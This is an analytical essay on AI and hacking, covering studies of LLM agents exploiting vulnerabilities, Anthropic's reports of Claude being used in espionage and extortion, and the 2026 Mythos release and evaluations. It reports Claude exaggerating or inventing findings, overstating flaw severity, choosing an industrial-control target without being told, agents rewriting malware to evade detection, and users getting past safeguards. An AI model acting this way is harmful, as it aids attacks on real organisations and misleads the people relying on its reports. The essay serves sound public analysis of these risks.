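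They summed up machine learning in hacking as "overhyped and yet still important". Their firmest near-term forecast concerned phishing, and they pointed to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as systems that could soon write the messages. In the longer term they expected more from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They admitted that this was speculative, but thought it imprudent to rule out a version that hackers could use within a few years, because experts had badly underestimated how soon reinforcement learning would master the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II.

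The CSET team's forecast was good for the years up to 2024, and better argued than most of the warnings or the dismissals. Its main weakness was that it considered language models as tools for writing deceptive messages but not for the hacking itself. Data and expertise, like the cost that Ilia Kolochenko had cited in 2018, became much smaller obstacles once companies sold ready-made models. The team had allowed for this, noting that expertise would matter less if tools became easy to use.

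One of the CSET team's examples now looks dated for the same reason. Chinese hackers stealing the plans of an American military cargo aircraft could not copy every file without attracting attention, and did not know which ones mattered. They sent lists of thousands of files to Su Bin, an aviation expert in Canada, who marked the ones worth taking. The team used this example to show how little of the work was automated. In 2025 the extortionist whom Anthropic caught gave Claude a similar job, going through stolen financial records.

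According to CSET, Buchanan told a House subcommittee that AI would change cyberattacks but not replace the human element. He gave a more urgent warning some years later.

### Schneier's wider idea of hacking

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, was more concerned with the future. In his April essay *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) used "hacking" to mean subverting any system of rules in a way its designers did not intend. Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021) quotes his warning that people would use AI to hack other people, and that AI systems would themselves become hackers, finding weaknesses in social, economic and political systems. He feared that AI systems would hack one another, with humans "little more than collateral damage".

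His main example was tax. In a summary for the Belfer Center, the Harvard institute that published the essay, he compared a tax code to a computer program, its loopholes to vulnerabilities, and accountants to hackers. He saw no reason why people could not train an AI on the world's tax laws, or on the rules of financial markets and elections, and he asked what it would find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* (2021), he told the RSA security conference in May that "all systems of rules can be hacked", because even careful rules are incomplete or inconsistent.

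Schneier described a possibility rather than making a dated forecast, so his warning is hard to score. Much of it also falls outside the argument about catastrophic attacks, since a machine that discovers tax loopholes might cost a government billions without damaging any computers. But his idea of AI systems that find and exploit weaknesses on their own was close to what academics began testing on software in 2024.

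### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

In February 2024, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign led by Daniel Kang released *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024), which described an agent made from a language model and tools such as a web browser. The group built test websites with 15 different flaws and told the agent to hack them, without saying what the flaws were. The agent succeeded on 11 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts when it used GPT-4. It succeeded on one with GPT-3.5 and on none with eight open-weight models. The group then tried the GPT-4 agent on about 50 live websites and found one flaw, on a site that recorded no personal information.

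The second study attracted more attention because it used flaws in real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly disclosed flaws. Specialists call such flaws "one-days" while some users have yet to install the fix. The team recreated the flawed software in isolation and gave the agent the official description of each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%, within five attempts. GPT-3.5, the same eight open-weight models and two widely used scanning programs exploited none.

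Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time, and counting the best of five makes the result look stronger. If attempts were independent, a 40% chance each time would give a 92% chance of at least one success in five. The researchers argued that an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is true, but on a real network each failure may alert somebody. They put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for half an hour of a specialist's time, and stressed that the $25 was only an estimate.

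Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws. Fang's team concluded that it was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But in the team's own tests, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws without descriptions and exploited only one of them. If finding flaws had been the only difficulty, it should have exploited most of the five, so the descriptions must have helped in some other way as well.

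Reporters drew opposite conclusions from the same paper. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* said that such agents could exploit most public vulnerabilities in real systems, which was a broad claim to base on 15 examples. It also noted that criminals had so far used language models mainly for phishing, basic malware and minor tasks. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* emphasised that GPT-4 was the only model that had succeeded.

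### The security researchers' objections

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who had commented on drafts of the CSET assessment, criticised both papers. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) complained that the February study described its test sites too vaguely and did not compare the agent with existing tools, which had automated some of the same attacks for years. He thought the agent's single discovery on 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected, was a better measure of its ability.

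Rohlf's objections to the April study were more serious. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he pointed out that 15 flaws were a tiny sample of the thousands reported each year. The team had also chosen flaws that were easy to reproduce. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%.

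Rohlf then searched for the flaws and found that other people had already published working exploits for 11 of them. The official database linked to these exploits, and most were only a few lines long. Because the agent could search the web, he thought it had probably found and adapted them. He tried giving GPT-4 one description without web access, and it failed because it lacked a detail that the published exploits contained. In his view, the study showed that GPT-4 was useful for automation, as a kind of "intelligent scanner", but not that it could write exploits itself.

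This would explain why the descriptions made so much difference, since an agent that knows exactly which flaw it faces also knows what to search for. A proper test of GPT-4 with the descriptions but without web access was still missing, and Rohlf's single trial was too small to replace it.

Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology raised a related doubt in an interview with IBM (Gregory, 2024). He called language models a co-pilot for hackers because they needed human instructions, and wondered whether the study had really involved no human intervention.

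Outsiders could not easily settle the matter because the researchers had published neither their code nor their prompts, the instructions they gave the model. Fang and colleagues said OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts, which they offered to share on request. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023, later updated), a study of a different hacking agent, also noted that the Illinois group had not disclosed the background documents it gave its agents. Rohlf saw little danger in publishing such material, since the attacks were old and criminals probably had similar tools. Critics of OpenAI had objected on much the same grounds when it withheld GPT-2. Rohlf also worried that research nobody could check would encourage people to treat AI models as dangerous and in need of control. The April paper had acknowledged partial funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker already criticised for supporting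 research on AI risk.

### Kang's reply

Kang answered the point about web access in a TechRepublic interview, which Jackson reported in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*. He accepted that the agent could read whatever was online. He used "autonomous" to mean that GPT-4 could make a plan to exploit a flaw, and he argued that a person would still need some knowledge of computer science to use published information.

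The other models had the same descriptions and tools and exploited nothing, which supports him. So GPT-4 was contributing something, even if only the ability to find a published exploit and make it work. But this is a smaller achievement than "autonomously" suggested to many readers. Kang made modest claims elsewhere. In *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, an article from his university's Siebel School, he presented the benefit as speed and low cost, and suggested that OpenAI offer the public a limited model and keep a fuller version for authorised developers.

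For the people who repair software, it may not matter much whether an agent invents an exploit or copies one. Arun Koshy, who had recommended Rohlf's critique on the security mailing list Dailydave, made this point two days later in *Re* (Koshy, 2024). Koshy wrote that what counts is how fast attackers can exploit a flaw and how fast defenders can fix it, and expected the defenders to lose. Defenders had often had some time to make repairs. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 disclosed flaws. An agent that needed only minutes would remove that delay, but it would save attackers much less time where somebody had already published a working exploit, as with most of the flaws in the Illinois study.

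Rohlf ended by claiming that language models helped defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers. He gave no measurements to support this, although he had criticised Fang's team for lack of evidence. His narrower claim, that there was little evidence of models discovering or exploiting complex new flaws, was fair in April 2024. Two years later, without human help, Anthropic's Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of 18 recently repaired flaws in the Firefox browser.

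### Without the descriptions

The Illinois group's third paper, first published that June, dealt with part of Rohlf's criticism. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, withheld the descriptions and made sure the agents did not look up the flaws online. They used only flaws that had become public after GPT-4's training data ended. They also used a team of agents instead of a single one, with one agent planning the work and others specialising in particular kinds of flaw.

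In the revised version of the paper, the team of agents exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five attempts, and 18% of single attempts succeeded. This is much better evidence that GPT-4 could find and exploit a flaw on its own. But the sample was still very small, and the choice of flaws clearly affected the results. A single GPT-4 agent that was given no descriptions of the flaws exploited about 21% of the new set, compared with 7% of the set in the April paper. *AutoPentest* (2025), which describes another hacking agent, gives the first version's results as 53% of 15 flaws.

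*AutoPentest* also questioned the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper. Security specialists normally use "zero-day" for a flaw that is not publicly known, but all of these flaws were in a public database. Zhu and colleagues used the term because the agents did not know about the flaws. The setting was a fair imitation of a real zero-day from the agents' point of view, but the researchers had picked flaws that they could already exploit by hand, so every target was certain to have an exploitable weakness, which someone searching for unknown flaws cannot assume.

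The distinction has since disappeared from some accounts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the Illinois results a qualitative shift and describes the flaws in the third paper as unpublished and previously unknown. It also states that commercial scanners had failed in the April study, although Fang's team had tested free ones. Schneier, whose essay had anticipated this kind of work, was more restrained, introducing the third paper simply as "interesting research" in his blog post *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*.

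### An official forecast and a flaw in SQLite

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organisations protect their computers, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods attackers already used. It expected the clearest gains in phishing, choosing targets and sorting through stolen data. Criminals with little skill would benefit, and this would probably add to the threat from ransomware. More advanced uses would require good training data, expertise and money, so the agency thought only the best-equipped attackers would manage them, and probably not before 2025.

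The agency's view was close to CSET's in 2020, but it gave more weight to what unskilled criminals might gain. The timing it predicted was about right, since the espionage campaign and the extortion case that Anthropic described both became public in the second half of 2025. Like CSET, the agency overestimated the data and expertise that attackers would need, since the attackers in both cases used a commercial model. Its central forecast is hard to check because victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI.

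In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. Google's researchers believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. They had reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

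Big Sleep worked without a description of the flaw or a published exploit, so Rohlf's main objection to the Illinois study did not apply. But the researchers had directed it to recent changes in one program's code, and they were looking for flaws to repair rather than running an attack. When they tried fuzzing afterwards, it did not find the same flaw in 150 hours of computing time. They still called their results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective.

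## Hacking in 2025 and 2026: an espionage report, Mythos and the remaining doubts

A year after Google announced Big Sleep's discovery, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to break into real organisations, with people doing only a small part of the work. Many security researchers were unconvinced. Over the following year the evidence that AI could hack became much stronger, but the catastrophic attack that some officials and executives expected did not happen.

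### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins and gave no exact number.

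People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Copies of Claude then looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. Anthropic estimated from the speed and number of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but did not publish the calculation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to use it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

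People spent very little time on the campaign, but they decided whom to attack, when to break in and what to take, so the percentage overstates how independent of them the campaign was. The operators also relied mainly on ordinary, freely available security tools. The software they built themselves mostly let Claude run those tools.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but still believed it had documented the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without people.

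### What the critics wanted to see

The report named no victims and did not explain how Anthropic knew that the group worked for the Chinese state. It also left out indicators of compromise, which security companies and governments routinely publish. These are traces an attacker leaves behind, such as the addresses of the computers used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explained that without these traces, other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them too.

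Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained in CyberScoop that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that outsiders had little way to verify the account. The Stack quoted a consultant who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and doubted that Claude had done as much as claimed, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic had also advised security teams to start using AI for defence, which added to the suspicion that it was advertising.

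Better evidence came from a different attack, in which somebody broke into several Mexican government organisations and a water utility serving the Monterrey area between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, examined 350 files from the attack on the utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reported the company's conclusion that Claude had been the intrusion's "primary technical executor", while OpenAI's models mostly analysed what the attackers had collected. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had used one of its models to summarise material from the hacked systems.

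In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the way of working it described in 2025. This time it published indicators of compromise. Part of its account also had outside support. It described Russian-speaking spies who stole data through hotel wireless networks, a method Microsoft had reported on in July.

Anthropic's account of the original campaign is still largely unverified, so Beaumont and the others were right to complain about the missing evidence. They were also right that the techniques were familiar. Dragos likewise found that AI had sped up known methods but had not produced new ones for attacking industrial equipment. But the Mexican case, which outsiders examined independently, showed that attackers could hand most of an intrusion to a chatbot.

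### The warning about Mythos

In late March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior government officials that an unreleased model called Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. *Fortune* had obtained a draft blog post in which Anthropic called the model "far ahead" of any other at hacking and expected similar models to outpace those defending computer systems. One person briefed on the coming models told Axios that a large-scale attack could come in 2026.

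Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws before other companies built equally capable models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

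Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that was 27 years old. Mythos was even further ahead of older models at writing exploits. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Mythos gained this ability through general improvements in programming and reasoning, without being trained specifically for it.

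Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is the closest Anthropic came to testing whether the model helped unskilled people. But software engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, and nobody compared them with colleagues using older tools.

The authors expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, as earlier tools for finding flaws had, but thought the transition might be "tumultuous". Over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unfixed, so they could describe very few. They published cryptographic hashes of some findings so that people could check their claims later, and promised to replace the hashes with the full details.

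RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of banks that week to warn them about Mythos. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the limited release had left out CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, although some other government agencies had access.

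### GPT-2 again

Commentators immediately recalled OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had signed that announcement, now helped lead Anthropic. Entrepreneur reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning that it used safety warnings to shape rules in its own favour. Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move".

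On 9 June Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Gary Marcus, who had urged people in April not to panic, saw a familiar routine. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described it as "Scare, hype, release" and pointed out that the world had not ended.

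Two quiet months proved little, because Anthropic had let only a limited group use the model in that time. It had also said from the start that it meant to release such models once it had safeguards in place and defenders had time to prepare. The timing of the release is harder to explain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said on 22 May that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. Anthropic released one 18 days later. By 22 May, software developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

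In June, three days after the release, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, because somebody had found a way past the safeguards. *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the company could not check every user's nationality and had to switch both models off for everyone temporarily. The administration was now treating the models as a security risk, though in April one of its advisers had accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

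Software developers could check whether Mythos's findings were real, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had worried about harms from GPT-2 that it had not yet seen. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a good way to create excitement, but expected that the caution was justified in this case.

### Can models find and exploit flaws?

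The best outside test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover required 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the takeover, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

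Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate, but a single complete takeover shows that the model could do it. The network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. In April Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six.

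In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in three of ten attempts. This partly supports Schneier's claim in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepted that publicly available models could already find many. Its stronger claim was about exploiting flaws, where Mythos far outperformed the company's earlier models. OpenAI came close to Mythos's result on AISI's first simulation within weeks, so withholding Mythos could not have kept such abilities out of other companies' models for long.

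Reports of a test on classified American systems show how easily claims about Mythos grew. In a headline based on Senate testimony, Paganini reported that the model broke into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems in hours. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026), citing the Associated Press, described an exercise with intelligence agencies in which Mythos found vulnerabilities. A model can find a flaw in a system without breaking into it, and the public accounts do not establish which happened.

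Software repairs are better evidence of what Mythos can do than headlines are. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations together published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before Mythos. Some of the increase may have come from people looking harder.

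Volunteers who maintain free software noticed the change too. The Decoder quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, as saying that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until they suddenly improved. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some without outside review, to 680 projects, which had repaired 629 of them, about one in eight.

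Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, has followed these figures most closely. In September, Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that parts of Anthropic's published records contradicted one another. When Claude and a program's maintainers had both rated a flaw, Claude called it serious 91.5% of the time and the maintainers 51.3%. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, and Stenberg's team accepted only one as a genuine vulnerability. Anthropic's 94% also includes real bugs that maintainers may decide are not worth fixing.

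Garrity's figures show that Anthropic overstated how serious many of the flaws were. They do not cast much doubt on AI's ability to find flaws, and Garrity still thought AI tools extremely valuable for this. Slow repairs may mean that the flaws are minor, or that volunteers cannot keep up. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

### Are attackers using them?

Attackers were using AI regularly by the autumn of 2026, though the evidence on how much it helped them is mixed. Anthropic's September report described Russian-speaking spies who had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the spies' malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters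 used Claude to steal data from companies, and at an airline they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Its examples only partly support this. A lone French-speaking activist did attack political parties and news organisations across Europe, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. But another group, which targeted some 50 organisations and looked for unknown flaws in security products, was less clearly unskilled. It included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company, so they were not amateurs. None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos; the attackers used weaker models.

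In November Google reported that attackers had, for the first time, automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws without human involvement. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico story, the hackers wrote their technical notes in Russian and attacked French websites in media, entertainment and education. Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* quoted Google's description of the flaws, which developers had already fixed but many websites had not yet patched. That is a narrower achievement than the headlines suggested, because attackers could learn from the fixes where to look. The attack still involved less human supervision than Anthropic had described a year earlier.

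The same article reported an FBI warning about ARTEX, a tool that various attackers had used since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations around the world. An AI agent linked to OpenAI had also attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during the summer, though there seems to have been no criminal intent.

Statistics on exploited flaws are less alarming. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 1,061 published flaws discovered with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the usual rate for all flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws known to be exploited rose by 10%, while the number published rose by 45%. Garrity judged the effect of AI "real but modest" and thought that defenders had so far gained more than attackers.

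This is useful evidence that publishing AI-found flaws had not set off a wave of attacks. But researchers had found and reported the 1,061 flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret, so we can learn little from the comparison about how many flaws attackers are finding. Garrity also noted that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, and the period he studied ended in June, the month a Mythos-class model first went on general sale.

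### Has there been mass harm?

Most of the documented attacks that relied on AI were thefts of data or money, some of them very large. None is known to have killed anyone or shut down essential services on a large scale. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017 that used no machine learning, did far more known damage than any of them.

In August 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies warned that attackers had started using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers, which run physical processes, in the energy, water and agricultural industries. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quoted them as calling this "not a theoretical risk". The agencies listed disruption, accidents and damaged equipment as possible results, but the article doesn't describe any that had happened.

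The attack on the Mexican water utility is the clearest documented attempt. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reported that Claude, without being told to, identified a system connected to the water controls as a valuable target. The attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. They tried to get in and failed, and Dragos found no sign that they had reached the controls. AI therefore led them to attempt a more dangerous attack than they had planned, but did not enable them to carry it out.

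Some other attacks did cause physical damage. Hackers who tampered with supermarket refrigeration in France spoiled food and started fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. In July attackers hit the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and there were signs that Iran was involved. Neither account mentions AI.

The same Turkish report described a test by the security company Frenos, in which three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water or power systems about 90% of the time. The best open-weight model did so 36% of the time. Like the early trials of AI and biology, the test involved only planning on paper. Frenos said the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the test had not shown that AI could carry out such attacks alone.

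### Changes of opinion

Ben Buchanan led the 2020 CSET assessment that called machine learning in hacking "overhyped and yet still important". In August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee quoted later testimony he had given as a professor at Johns Hopkins University in its review of the lessons of the September 11 attacks. He compared AI to the threat that the government had failed to imagine before 2001. He said that the technology was advancing faster than institutions were adapting, and that private companies held the most important information.

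Buchanan was speaking about AI in general, and in 2020 he already thought it unwise to rule out rapid progress, so his view has changed mainly in urgency. Anthropic's April post about Mythos lists a Ben Buchanan among its contributors. If this is the same person, he had seen some of that private information, but he had also worked with one of the companies concerned.

Anthropic's public account of its models changed within weeks. As Carlini and colleagues recalled, the company wrote in March 2026 that its best model at the time was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. By the end of that month, the company was privately warning officials about Mythos, and in April it withheld that model from the public because the model was so good at both.

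Many security professionals were also worried. In a Dark Reading poll that Axios cited in March, 48% of respondents expected AI agents to be the leading means of attack in 2026, more than chose any other option.

### Thirty years of the same script

Sean Lawson, who had traced the "cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings back to 1991, thought AI companies were repeating them. In October 2026 Axios reported that the companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI disaster and hurrying to educate members of Congress. They expected the disaster within six to twelve months, most likely as a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water.

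In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) found the exercise familiar. In the 1990s RAND had named a series of war games "The Day After", after a 1983 television film about nuclear war. One, published in 1996, imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. Similar exercises had followed the RAND games for decades, some broadcast live on television and some little more than advertisements for security companies.

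Lawson accepted that planning for disasters is useful, but he objected that reporters and politicians treat the scenarios themselves as evidence, reasoning that if such serious people are worried, there must be something to worry about. The companies that write the scenarios can then use the fear to get policies that suit them.

Lawson also thought that such warnings had done harm before. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) disputed that the government had lacked imagination before September 11. He recalled that officials in the late 1990s had imagined cyberterrorism, biological terrorism and many other exotic threats, and did not know which to concentrate on, and that the hijackers then used ordinary aircraft. As a student in 1999, he had written reports on Aum Shinrikyo for a database of chemical and biological incidents.

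Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, drew the opposite lesson in the *New York Times*. In her experience, the signs of danger are often visible, but nobody puts them together convincingly enough to make people act. Lawson could answer that people have been putting such signs together since 1991 and that their conclusions have always been wrong.

A better reply is that the evidence is now of a different kind. The war games of the 1990s combined real weaknesses in important systems with an imagined enemy who would exploit them. By 2026 a government laboratory had watched a model take over a simulated network, software companies had repaired hundreds of flaws that AI found, and several organisations had caught attackers using AI in real intrusions. Thirty years of failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust scenarios, but not to dismiss measured results. Those forecasts also come from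 a period when every serious attack needed skilled people, and AI seems to be changing that.

This reply works better for the claim that attacks will become cheaper and more common than for the claim that a catastrophe is close. Russian hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 without AI, yet such attacks have remained rare. States with the skill may hold back because they fear retaliation or have nothing to gain, and a better model would not change that. It would matter more for criminals and small groups, who have less to fear from retaliation and have lacked the skill. People will at least be able to check the companies' forecast by October 2027.
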